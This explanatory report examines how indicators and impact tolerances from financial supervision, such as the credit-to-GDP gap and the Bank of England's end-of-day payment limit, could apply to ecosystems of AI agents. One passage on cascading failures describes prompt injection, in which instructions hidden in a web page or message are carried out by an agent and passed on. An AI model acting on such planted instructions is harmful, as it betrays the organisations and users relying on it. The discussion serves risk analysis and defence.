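# Measurable indicators and tolerances for the stability of AI agent ecosystems

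## What an indicator and a tolerance are, and what could become unstable

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents that belong to different organisations and interact or depend on the same models and services. It is stable if it keeps supplying the services people rely on when some of its parts fail. A law or a supervisor can make stability an objective, but checking progress towards it requires two kinds of number: indicators, which show whether the risk of a serious failure is growing, and tolerances, which set the maximum acceptable disruption.

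Financial supervisors already use both indicators and tolerances. They use the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of lending to national income is from its long-run trend, as a warning indicator for banking crises. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) gives the tolerance that the financial system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they fall due.

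### Where agents of different organisations meet

Most agents now in commercial use have a large language model at their core. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal study, Reed, Austria and colleagues write that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Software that checks the stock, picks the supplier and sends the order is therefore an agent, but a chatbot that drafts an order for a clerk to send is not.

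Shopping is one place where agents cross from one organisation to another. An agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it, and each retailer decides whether to allow such agents, according to *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) from the payments news site PYMNTS. Retailers are also putting their own shopping agents on their websites, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026), so agents could soon act for both the buyer and the seller in a sale.

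American health care is already close to that. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) describes hospitals using AI to code and bill for treatment, and insurers using AI to review and deny the bills. Many of these tools are probably not agents in the strict sense, but they do act on one another across companies.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Freight companies such as DHL use agents from HappyRobot to agree rates with carriers, whose representatives are also mostly human.

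Dependence on the same model has gone much further, and it doesn't require agents to have any contact with each other. On 23 November 2026, requests to at least five of Anthropic's Claude models began to return errors. The fault affected the company's chat service, its coding agent and the API that other firms use to build on its models, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a log from the independent outage tracker IsAIDownNow. Two firms that had never dealt with each other could have had their agents fail at the same time.

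### What instability would look like

UK law gives the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee the task of finding and reducing systemic risks. The Bank's working definition is that a stable financial system supplies vital services and absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them. This definition also works well for agent ecosystems. A service is vital if its interruption would seriously harm people or firms beyond its provider and direct customers. Trouble in an agent ecosystem matters to a supervisor when it threatens such a service.

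The simplest form of instability is that the service stops. In June 2018 a partial failure at Visa Europe left 5.2 million card transactions in the UK and elsewhere unprocessed, and the Bank of England used its legal powers to make the company carry out the recommendations of an independent review. An equivalent for AI agents is still hypothetical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of a power grid under decentralised AI control, in which a mistake leads to a widespread blackout.

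Many agents could also fail at once. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and a shared model is an obvious cause. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee, shows mathematically that when a fleet of agents runs on one model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding more agents does not lower. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how high the floor is in practice.

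Different firms' agents may also make the same choice at the same time because their models learned from overlapping data. Reed and colleagues regard this as a new risk because, they argue, correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. That seems too strong, since the Bank of England's own example of similar processes failing in the same way is the mis-selling of payment protection insurance by UK banks between 1990 and 2010. Agents do add exact copying, because a flaw in one specification recurs in every agent that runs on it.

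Correlated failure is hard to recognise from a single event. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbots of three competing companies, had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* noted that the companies had identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden shared dependency. Either way, a firm that had counted on switching from one to another could have found its backup failing too.

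Finally, failures can cascade, meaning that each failure can cause more. A cascade among agents might start with a simple error, such as a wrong quantity that one company's agent passes to another's. It might also start with an attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message so that an agent reading the text carries them out and passes them on. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours. This count doesn't measure how far any of the instructions spread.

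The indicators and tolerances discussed here concern interruption, so they don't cover harms that leave services running. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reported a study that put the added cost of AI-assisted hospital coding at $942 million through 2025. The study was by the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, who are a party to the dispute. If the figure is right, the interaction of AI systems has been expensive, but no service stopped. Darius and colleagues would count slow erosion of that kind as a systemic risk if it grew large enough.

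### From an objective to an action

An invented example shows how a supervisor could get from a general aim to a decision. Suppose 1,000 organisations, including shops, pharmacies and hospitals, run ordering agents, which watch stock levels and place orders with suppliers. Each agent runs on a model from one of four providers. Provider A serves 40 per cent of the organisations, B 30 per cent, C 20 per cent and D 10 per cent. B and C are separate companies with separate models, but both rent computers from the same cloud company.

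A supervisor responsible for this ecosystem would have to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. **The objective.** A systemic-stability objective is the aim of keeping the ecosystem's vital services running when parts of it fail. On its own it is too general to monitor.
2. **The vital service.** The ordering agents are not themselves the thing to protect. What matters to the public is that medicines and food keep arriving, and the agents matter so far as deliveries depend on them.
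3. **The impact tolerance.** This is the most disruption to the service that the supervisor judges bearable, usually stated as a length of time. Here it would depend on how long existing stocks last, so a pharmacy would have a shorter limit than a furniture shop.
4. **The indicators.** An indicator is a number, computed the same way each time, that tracks a risk to stability. Candidates here include concentration (the degree to which many users depend on few suppliers) and substitutability (how quickly and fully a user can replace one supplier with another).
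5. **The thresholds.** A threshold is the value of an indicator at which the supervisor must act or explain why not. A rule of this kind, in which the number gives a public reference point and officials decide with reasons, goes by the name of guided discretion.
6. **The action.** The supervisor might require pharmacies to keep a tested arrangement with a second provider, or to show that staff can place orders by hand.

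Starting at the fourth step would leave no way to tell which values of the indicator are bad, even though data on market shares may be easier to get than agreement about what counts as vital. If every organisation could move to another provider in five minutes, provider A's 40 per cent share would be a minor concern. If moving took two months, even D's 10 per cent might be too much for the hospitals among its customers.

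The Bank of England describes one such episode. In November 2023 a ransomware attack hit ICBC Financial Services, which cleared trades in US government bonds for many short-term traders. This role was concentrated, but the attack had limited wider effects because substitutability was high, meaning that traders had several other ways to deal.

The example unrealistically assumes that the shares and the common cloud are known. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot influence or observe which models its trading partners use unless an agreement obliges them to disclose it. An organisation that uses provider B and keeps C in reserve might believe it has a backup because it does not know that both depend on the same cloud.

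### How an indicator differs from a tolerance

An indicator shows whether risk is building up, and a tolerance sets how much harm is too much. They are easy to confuse because both can end up as a number in a rule. The supervisor measures an indicator on ordinary days, while a tolerance applies once something has gone wrong. For example, the Bank of England's limit for payments applies in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and the Bank uses regular cyber stress tests, which are exercises built on an imagined incident, to explore whether firms could stay within the limit.

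Indicators and tolerances can also be wrong in different ways. History can show that an indicator is a poor guide, for example if it stayed flat before past crises. Data can show what happens to patients after a given number of hours without medicine deliveries, but not how many hours are acceptable. Setting that tolerance is a judgement about harm, and somebody has to be accountable for it.

The same quantity can be used for both an indicator and a tolerance. For example, the length of actual outages is an indicator, and the longest outage the supervisor will accept is a tolerance. Comparing them only makes sense if outages are measured consistently. On 23 November, Anthropic announced a fix 18 minutes after its first notice of the errors, while IsAIDownNow recorded 1 hour 18 minutes before the service looked normal. Either figure is defensible as the outage's duration, but a series that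 mixed the two methods would be useless.

A supervisor needs both kinds of number because neither can be worked out from the other. An ecosystem with dozens of providers might take days to recover from a fault in software they all share, while one that relies heavily on a single provider might recover in minutes if that provider is very good at handling faults.

### Early warning and trouble under way

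Indicators also differ in timing. An early-warning indicator rises long enough before trouble for people to act, while other indicators change only after trouble has started. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT during the September outages. A supervisor can see from such a count that something is broken and roughly how large the problem is. The count could prompt a pharmacy to start ordering by hand before its stocks run low, but it comes too late for anyone to sign a contract with a second provider.

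A warning is early only if it leaves enough time for the action it is supposed to trigger. When one provider's share rises over a year, there may be time to arrange and test alternatives, but when error rates rise over ten minutes, there may only be time to switch traffic to an alternative that already exists. Calling an indicator early-warning makes little sense without saying what someone would do on seeing it and how long that would take.

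### Missed crises and false alarms

A threshold turns an indicator into a signal, which can be wrong in two ways. The supervisor misses a crisis if the indicator stays below the threshold and a crisis follows, and gets a false alarm if the indicator crosses the threshold and no crisis follows. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both errors requires a better indicator.

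The noise-to-signal ratio summarises the trade-off. It is the rate of false alarms divided by the rate of correctly signalled crises, so a lower value is better. However, a threshold that is too high can still have a very low ratio, because it may almost never give a false alarm but catch only one crisis in three. A supervisor therefore has to look at missed crises separately and decide how bad they are relative to false alarms. In the ordering example, a false alarm might mean that hospitals pay for backup arrangements they turn out not to need, while a missed crisis might mean that they run out of drugs. Most people would accept quite a few false alarms to avoid running out, although organisations that have paid for several unneeded backups may stop taking the signal seriously.

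An alarm that prevents a crisis may look false in the record. If a supervisor sees concentration rising and makes organisations set up alternatives, and no crisis follows, nobody can be sure afterwards whether the intervention prevented a crisis or the alarm was false.

A larger difficulty is that estimating either error rate requires a record of past crises. That record is missing even for operational failures in finance. The Bank of England wrote in March 2024 that no operational incident in the UK financial sector had yet led to financial instability. Agent ecosystems are newer, and until they have a history of crises, the evidence for any threshold has to come from smaller incidents, experiments, other industries and simulated failures. Reed and colleagues note that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

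## The credit-to-GDP gap, a warning signal for banking crises

Unlike serious failures of AI agents, banking crises are common enough to study. Economists can list them by country and date, and check how debt, house prices and bank profits changed in the years before. In early tests, the best single warning signal was the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio.

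Supervisors use the gap to help decide how much capital banks should have. Capital is money from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that supervisors can raise in good times and release in bad ones. The Committee chose the gap as the guide for setting the buffer.

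### How to compute the gap

The calculation starts with credit, or what households and companies outside the financial sector owe. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) tested the gap in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They left out government debt because it tends to grow slowly in booms and quickly after a crisis. The figure should ideally include credit from every kind of lender, but they had to use bank lending alone for every country except the United States.

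The next step is to divide credit by GDP, since a larger economy can carry more debt. If private debt is 1,500 billion and the economy produces 1,000 billion a year, the ratio is 150 per cent. The ratio tends to drift upwards for decades as a country's financial system develops, so the warning has to come from a rise above that trend rather than from the level itself.

To estimate the drift, economists use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through an uneven series. If c is the ratio in each quarter t and μ is the trend, the filter picks the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

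Σ (cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ [(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend's slope changes. The smoothing parameter λ sets the weight of the second part. If λ were zero, the trend would match the data exactly and the gap would always be zero. As λ gets very large, the trend approaches a straight line.

For quarterly output data, economists usually set λ at 1,600, which suits business cycles of around seven and a half years. Lending booms and busts take longer. The crises in the sample came once every 20 to 25 years on average, and Drehmann and colleagues assumed a financial cycle lasts four times as long as a business cycle. Because λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, they calculated 1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600 and rounded it to 400,000. This makes the trend bend very slowly, so a lending boom of several years shows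 up as a gap instead of being absorbed into the trend.

The filter is also one-sided, meaning the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. A supervisor in early 1988 could not have seen data from 1989, so a test that included later data would make the indicator look better than it could have been at the time. The researchers required at least five years of data before using a trend, and would have preferred ten.

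The last step is to subtract the trend from the ratio. If the trend in the example is 144 per cent, the gap is 150 − 144 = 6 percentage points.

### Testing the gap against past crises

Drehmann and colleagues studied more than 40 banking crises in 36 countries, using quarterly data that began in 1960 for some countries. The credit data went back far enough to test the gap on 36 of the crises. Using a method called signal extraction, they picked a threshold and counted the signal as on in every quarter when the gap was above it. An "on" signal was correct if a crisis began within the next three years, and an "off" signal was correct if none did.

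They chose a three-year window because they thought the exact timing of a crisis was close to unpredictable, but that an indicator could detect the build-up of weaknesses that make a crisis possible. They ignored signals in the first two years of a crisis because it had already begun.

They repeated the exercise for a range of thresholds:

| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises signalled | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
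|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 4 | 83% | 29% | 35% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 8 | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| 12 | 53% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 13% |

The second column is a share of the 36 crises, and the third is a share of the quiet quarters, meaning those that no crisis followed within three years. At a threshold of 10 points, the gap signalled 24 of the 36 crises (67 per cent) and gave a false alarm in 11 per cent of the quiet quarters, so the noise-to-signal ratio is 11/67, or 16 per cent. At 2 points, it signalled 32 crises but gave a false alarm in more than a third of the quiet quarters.

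The 14-point threshold has the lowest ratio in the table, but it missed more than half of the crises. The researchers therefore chose the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that caught at least two thirds of crises. They described this as a compromise, because nobody can observe how much policymakers mind a missed crisis compared with a false alarm. They also reported that a cut-off of one half or three quarters would not have changed their main conclusions, though it might have changed the chosen threshold. The 10-point threshold only just met the two-thirds requirement, and if it had missed one more crisis, the rule would have picked 8 points.

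Other indicators did worse under the same rule. The next best was the difference between credit growth and GDP growth, with a ratio of 23 per cent. The ratios for measures of banks' profits and losses were all at least 70 per cent, partly because these measures hardly moved in the years before a crisis.

The columns don't directly show a supervisor how likely a crisis is once the gap passes 10 points. If crises come every 20 to 25 years, roughly one calendar quarter in seven or eight falls within the three years before a crisis. Combining that with the 67 and 11 per cent gives about a one-in-two chance that a crisis will follow within three years. The real figure is probably lower, because a crisis counts as signalled even if the gap was above the threshold for only part of the three years. So warnings from even the best indicator in the study were wrong about as often as they were right,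 but a one-in-two chance of a banking crisis is worth acting on.

Some of the false alarms may also have been signs of real banking trouble. The gap often started to rise more than three years before a crisis, and the test counted those early signals as errors. It did the same when banks came under severe strain but no full crisis followed.

### From the gap to a capital buffer

The Basel guide turns the gap into a buffer along a straight line. The buffer is zero when the gap is 2 points or less, and 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points or more. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more.) In between, the formula is:

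buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

For the 6-point gap in the example, the buffer is 2.5 × 4/8 = 1.25 per cent, so a bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 billion would need an extra 1.25 billion of capital. The sliding scale makes the choice of threshold matter less, because a weak signal at 3 points requires much less extra capital than a strong one at 10.

Banks need time to raise capital, so supervisors announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, while a cut applies at once, according to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* (2026). A warning that came only in the last year before a crisis would therefore be nearly useless. Drehmann and colleagues found that the gap predicted crises almost as well when they counted only those two or three years ahead.

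A country's credit-to-GDP gap leaves out what its banks have lent abroad. German and Swiss banks lost heavily in the 2007–08 crisis, largely on loans to foreign borrowers, above all in the United States. The Basel rule partly addresses this by making each bank's buffer a weighted average of the buffer rates in the countries where it lends. If a bank does 60 per cent of its lending in a country with a rate of 2 per cent and the rest in a country with a rate of 1 per cent, its buffer is 1.6 per cent.

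Under guided discretion, supervisors can set the buffer at a different rate from the one the formula gives. Anyone with the published statistics can calculate the formula's rate and see when officials have departed from it. The argument for having a formula is largely political. During a boom, banks are profitable, borrowers are happy and few people want to hear that lending has gone too far, so a public figure helps officials make that case. The argument for discretion is that every threshold in the table above produces errors.

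Officials look at much more than the gap. The Bank of England sets the UK buffer rate by first assessing private debt and asset prices, then how well banks would cope with a shock, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). When the Czech central bank raised its buffer by a quarter of a percentage point in 2026, it cited strong lending, rising debt and house prices, according to RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*.

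Discretion can also make it hard for outsiders to tell a considered decision to wait from reluctance to annoy the banks. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026) quotes an official who thought that economic fundamentals did not justify all the differences in how early and how boldly countries had raised their buffers.

### Why the gap cannot time the release

Once a crisis begins, supervisors need to release the buffer quickly so that banks can absorb losses without cutting lending. The gap is a poor guide to when to release it because the gap can keep rising after trouble starts. Suppose the crisis cuts GDP in the example by 4 per cent, from 1,000 to 960 billion, while debt stays at 1,500 billion. The ratio rises from 150 to about 156 per cent, and a mechanical rule would require struggling banks to hold more capital.

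Debt may grow for a while after a crisis begins, because firms draw on credit lines that banks have already agreed to and banks hesitate to call in loans. In the historical data, the gap stayed high for one to two years. When Drehmann and colleagues tested it as a release signal, it identified at most 14 per cent of crises.

Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, react much faster. They passed 2 percentage points in three of the four crises for which data existed. They also passed it in many calm periods, and in 2007 in Canada and Australia, which had no banking crisis. The researchers concluded that supervisors would have to rely on judgement more for the release than for the build-up.

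### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism concerns the trend. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, used 63 successive editions of the data to calculate the US gap as officials would have seen it in each quarter, then compared it with the gap calculated from the full history. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

Corrections to the credit and GDP figures explained little of this. The main cause was that the filter has no later data at the end of a series, so it can't distinguish the start of a boom from a lasting change in how much people borrow. In late 2001 and the spring of 2003, the US gap calculated at the time would have triggered a requirement for extra capital, but the later version would not have. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that acting on the signal would have held back the recovery from the 2001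 recession. Lending could have fallen substantially, although interest rates on loans would have risen only modestly.

Drehmann and colleagues replied that supervisors never have future data, so the gap should be judged by how well the version available at the time predicts crises. They reran their test with a trend calculated from the whole history, including later data. Among thresholds that caught two thirds of crises, the lowest noise-to-signal ratio was 17 per cent, against 16 per cent for the ordinary version. In a smaller sample, the whole-history trend did slightly better. It seems that a more accurate gap would not have given a much better warning.

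That answers the question about prediction, but Edge and Meisenzahl also asked how much harm false alarms do, and a low average rate of false alarms does not reduce the harm from any one of them. It is also debatable whether the 2003 alarm was false. Drehmann and colleagues date the US crisis to the third quarter of 2007, a little over four years later, so the alarm would count as false under their own test, though many people would now call it early.

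The economist James Hamilton made a broader criticism in 2018, arguing that nobody should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter at all. He pointed out that it can create cycles that have no basis in the data, and that it behaves differently at the end of a series than in the middle. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman accepted these criticisms in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter* (2018), but replied that a gap is only an indicator and should be judged by how well it warns of crises. They compared gaps computed in several ways and found none that outperformed the standard one. Hamilton's preferred method, which forecasts the ratio from its own past values, did poorly when they applied it in real time.

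Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina proposed watching GDP growth instead of credit, because they thought banks get into trouble in recessions. Drehmann and colleagues replied that lending and output often move in opposite directions, since credit kept growing in more than half of the recessions in their data. GDP growth also did badly in the test, with a noise-to-signal ratio of at least 60 per cent.

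*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014), a later reply to critics, accepted that many of the objections had merit. It argued that some critics had mistaken the purpose of the buffer, which is to protect banks and not to smooth the whole economy. One objection was that the gap might give poor warnings in emerging economies, and later evidence supports it. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that crises in those economies are less closely linked to earlier credit growth.

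### What happened when supervisors used it

After the 2008 crisis, the filter's slowness caused more trouble than the false alarms. Years of heavy borrowing had pulled the trend upwards, and it kept rising after borrowers began to pay down their debts. The gap turned deeply negative in countries such as the UK and the United States and stayed there for years. The Basel guide gives a buffer of zero when the gap is negative, and many officials felt they couldn't justify anything higher.

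About 85 jurisdictions had introduced a framework for the buffer since 2016, but only 17 had a rate above zero when Covid struck in early 2020, according to Miettinen and Nier. The ECB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build up resilience early in the cycle* (2025) puts countercyclical buffers in the European Union at 0.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019, out of 4.0 per cent for all capital buffers combined.

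The gap warns of crises that grow out of lending booms, so it would be unfair to count the pandemic as a crisis it missed. The mistake was in the policy, which made banks' protection against every kind of shock depend on an indicator of trouble from lending booms.

Most of the countries that had a buffer released all of it. Studies from Hong Kong, the UK and the euro area found that this supported lending, especially by banks that had been close to their minimum requirements. But governments were also guaranteeing loans and restricting bank dividends at the time, so it is difficult to say how much of the lending was due to the release.

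Many supervisors have since adopted a positive neutral buffer, under which banks build up some releasable capital in ordinary times, when officials judge risks to be neither low nor high. Supervisors can then raise the buffer if warning signs such as a rising gap appear. The Basel Committee's 2024 survey lists neutral rates from 0.5 per cent in Greece to 2 per cent in countries including the UK, the Netherlands and Sweden. Hong Kong changed its law so that excessive credit growth was no longer a condition for a buffer.

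The neutral rate has no formula comparable to the one for the gap. The Dutch central bank started from the worst losses its banks had suffered between 2007 and 2016, about €12 billion, while others rely on stress tests or expert judgement. The UK's experience suggests that even the top of the Basel scale, 2.5 per cent, may be too low for a severe crisis. According to Bank of England analysis, British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2007.

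The positive neutral approach had become common in Europe by 2026. According to the *Annual Report 2025* of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, 25 European countries had a positive buffer in force or announced on 31 March 2026, and 17 followed a positive neutral approach. Greece was raising its rate even though its authorities thought cyclical risks were limited. Bulgaria and Croatia were raising theirs because credit was growing fast, which was the older reason for doing so. Outside Europe, the Philippines adopted a positive neutral rate in May 2026, according to the Inquirer's *BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks* (2026).

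The gap therefore has a smaller role than the Basel Committee gave it in 2010. Supervisors can still use it to decide when to raise the buffer above the neutral rate, but they no longer wait for it before requiring the first layer of protection. A standing buffer has a cost in every quiet year, but it also protects against shocks that nobody forecast.

### What made the gap testable

The credit-to-GDP gap has faults, but people can use evidence to argue about it, partly because economists broadly agree on what a banking crisis is. Drehmann and colleagues took most of their crisis dates from published databases and settled the rest by judgement and by asking central banks. They acknowledged that some dates are open to dispute. Nobody has a comparable list for agent ecosystems. The errors in Anthropic's models on 23 November 2026 might count as a crisis, a near miss or a routine problem, and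 until someone decides which, we can't judge whether an indicator was right about them.

Credit and GDP also come from official statistics that go back decades and have roughly the same definitions from year to year. For agents, the nearest equivalent might be the share of vital services that depend on each model provider, but no statistical office publishes that figure. The researchers also required five years of data before computing a trend, and most commercial agents have not existed that long.

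The number of crises available for testing an indicator matters as well. Besides the gap, Drehmann and colleagues tested the cost of insuring against bank defaults, for which they had data on only four crises. When they raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 percentage points, the indicator went from signalling none of the crises to signalling all of them. They warned readers not to rely on the result. Any indicator for agents would have similarly little data after the first three or four serious failures.

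Many of the 36 crises were part of the global crisis of 2007–08, so they provide fewer than 36 independent tests of the gap. Still, countries have different banks, laws and housing markets, so each provides at least a partly separate test. Agent ecosystems may not divide up in this way, because customers in many countries use the same few model providers, and one provider's failure could affect all its customers on the same day. The Capability Surge Index, an AI indicator modelled on the gap, can use the same formula, but it would have no comparable set of past crises on which to base its thresholds.

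## The Bank of England's limit on payment disruption

Economists needed a long list of past crises to test the credit-to-GDP gap because it is a kind of forecast. A tolerance is not a forecast, so a supervisor can set one before anything has gone badly wrong. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did this in 2021, when it decided that the financial system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios.

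### How the Committee chose the service and the limit

The Committee was originally worried about cyber attacks. In June 2018 it agreed to set impact tolerances, which limit how long critical financial companies can take to restore vital services after an attack. It agreed that these limits should sit at the point beyond which disruption would cause material economic harm. The March 2021 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* makes clear that the Committee still tolerates some disruption, because some of it is merely annoying and preventing all of it would cost more than it is worth.

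The Bank recognises three groups of vital services: payments and settlement (the final exchange of money and assets after a deal), channelling savings to borrowers, and insuring against or spreading risk. The Committee started with payments, probably because disruption there causes harm fastest. A shop notices within minutes when its card machine stops working, while a firm may not need a new loan for months.

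The Committee based the limit on the "value date", the date on which a payment is due, for largely practical reasons. The industry already understood the concept, and firms could plan around it. It also fitted international standards, under which payment systems and other financial market infrastructures should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a cyber disruption and complete settlement by the end of that day. The Committee also drew on a 2019 pilot stress test, but the record contains no estimate of how much more harm results when a payment arrives a day late instead of an hour late.

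The limit is a deadline, so how long an outage can last depends on when it starts. Suppose the payment day ends at 6 pm. A bank can stay within the limit after an eight-hour outage that starts at 9 am if it clears the backlog in the last hour, but a two-hour outage that starts at 5 pm makes it miss the deadline.

A deadline suits payments because much of the harm comes from money not arriving when someone is counting on it. Banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so a bank that can't send money may leave others short. The Bank of England cites a 2022 study by Kotidis and Schreft of a cyber attack on an American technology provider. The attack hampered several banks' payments over Fedwire, a US system for large transfers, and banks that received less money than expected had to draw on their reserves or borrow. The study is good evidence of how the harm spreads, but because those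 banks coped, it can't show how long a disruption must last before the harm becomes material.

### Why the limit starts from harm

Nobody can estimate the probability of a successful cyber attack with much confidence, because attackers change their methods and serious attacks on any one payment system are rare. This would have been a problem if the Committee had started from the probability of failure, for example by requiring that payments stop no more than once in 50 years. A bank that believed an attack was very unlikely might also have concluded that it didn't need a recovery plan.

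A limit based on harm avoids both problems, because firms have to assume that the disruption has happened. Someone waiting for wages also cares little whether a criminal or a botched software update caused the delay. In March 2023 the Committee extended the tolerance from cyber incidents to all operational disruptions that stop firms making critical payments (Bank of England, 2023).

The phrase "severe but plausible" still requires a rough judgement about likelihood, because someone has to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to prepare for. The tolerance also doesn't determine how much a bank should spend on staying within it. A bank that could meet the deadline in nine bad scenarios out of ten would still need some idea of how likely the tenth is before paying for a second data centre.

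### What individual firms do

The Committee's limit applies to the financial system as a whole, and no single bank can guarantee that it is met. UK regulators therefore also require banks, insurers and market infrastructures to set their own tolerances. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

A bank first identifies its important business services, which are things customers use, such as sending a payment, rather than the internal systems behind them. For each service, it sets the maximum tolerable disruption. This always includes a length of time, and the bank adds other measures where relevant, such as the number of customers affected or the value of the payments delayed. For example, a bank might set limits of 24 hours without transfers for any customer and 50,000 customers without them at any one time.

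Next, the bank maps what the service depends on. Sasha Mills, the Bank of England's head of financial market infrastructure, listed these dependencies as people, processes, technology, facilities and information in a speech reported by The Stack, a technology news site. The map might show that two services the bank regards as separate rely on the same database. The bank then tests the service against severe but plausible scenarios. If the disruption would exceed the tolerance, the bank has to invest in fixing the weakness. The board has to approve and regularly review the list of services and the tolerances.

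The largest banks and insurers also have to consider whether a disruption could harm other firms or markets, and whether the Committee has set a tolerance for the service. A large bank might judge that its own customers could tolerate a two-day delay, but for critical payments it would have to weigh that against the Committee's end-of-day limit.

### When paying on time does more harm than paying late

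The Committee accepted from the start that firms should sometimes miss the deadline. If an attack had corrupted a bank's data, rushing to recover by the end of the day could spread the damage. The Bank designed its 2022 cyber stress test around this problem.

The test was a voluntary paper exercise for large and small firms connected to a retail payment system, the kind that households and shops use. In the scenario, an attacker with help from an insider changed payee details at two firms at the same time to redirect payments, and the firms discovered this outside business hours. The exercise assumed the attack had succeeded and did not examine the defences that might have prevented it, according to *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, a letter to firms (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023).

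Suppose an attacker has altered 2,000 of the 100,000 payments a bank has to send, and the bank can't tell which. If it sends everything, 98,000 payments arrive on time and 2,000 go to thieves, who may move the money on before anyone can recover it. If it sends nothing, all 100,000 are late. With a clean copy of the payee details, the bank could pick out the 2,000 and send the rest. This is why Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to prepare, in advance, tools for checking their data, and expected payment systems to be a key source of clean data.

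The Committee concluded from the test that firms might not always be able to meet the deadline when data were corrupted or an outside provider was down. A firm may be unable to restore its service until that provider has recovered. But firms could reduce the harm in the meantime, for example by handing out emergency cash or by extending overdrafts so that people whose wages are late can still buy food.

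In March 2023 the Committee kept the end-of-day limit but recognised both exceptions. Where recovery on time would be impossible or would threaten financial stability, firms should have other measures ready to limit losses at other firms, knock-on failures and a loss of public confidence. Firms have to plan and test these measures beforehand.

This seems right in principle, but it makes the tolerance harder to check. Anyone can see whether a payment arrived by the end of the day, but judging whether a bank was right to hold it back requires knowing what the bank knew at the time and how well it looked after its customers. The exercise was also exploratory, with no pass mark, and Breeden and Mackinnon did not report how many firms would have met the deadline.

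### The 2024 test

The next test covered wholesale services, which financial institutions provide to one another. The Bank of England asked providers and users of these services to model a cyber attack affecting the settlement of transactions. The three versions were a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack, according to FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. Participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank and its arm for supervising banks and insurers, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published the findings in July 2025.

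Some participants chose not to process any transactions during the disruption, for two reasons given in Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025). Some of them thought processing part of the load would make it harder to reconcile their records afterwards and so delay the return to normal. Others thought the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some customers' payments ahead of others.

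The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, rejected the second reason. It thinks that giving priority to the payments that matter most for financial stability is unlikely to break the rules, and that sticking rigidly to the order in which payments arrived is more likely to. The first reason is harder to dismiss because it resembles the Committee's own argument about corrupted data. A firm that stops everything may be preventing worse disruption, or it may just be making its own recovery easier while harming other firms.

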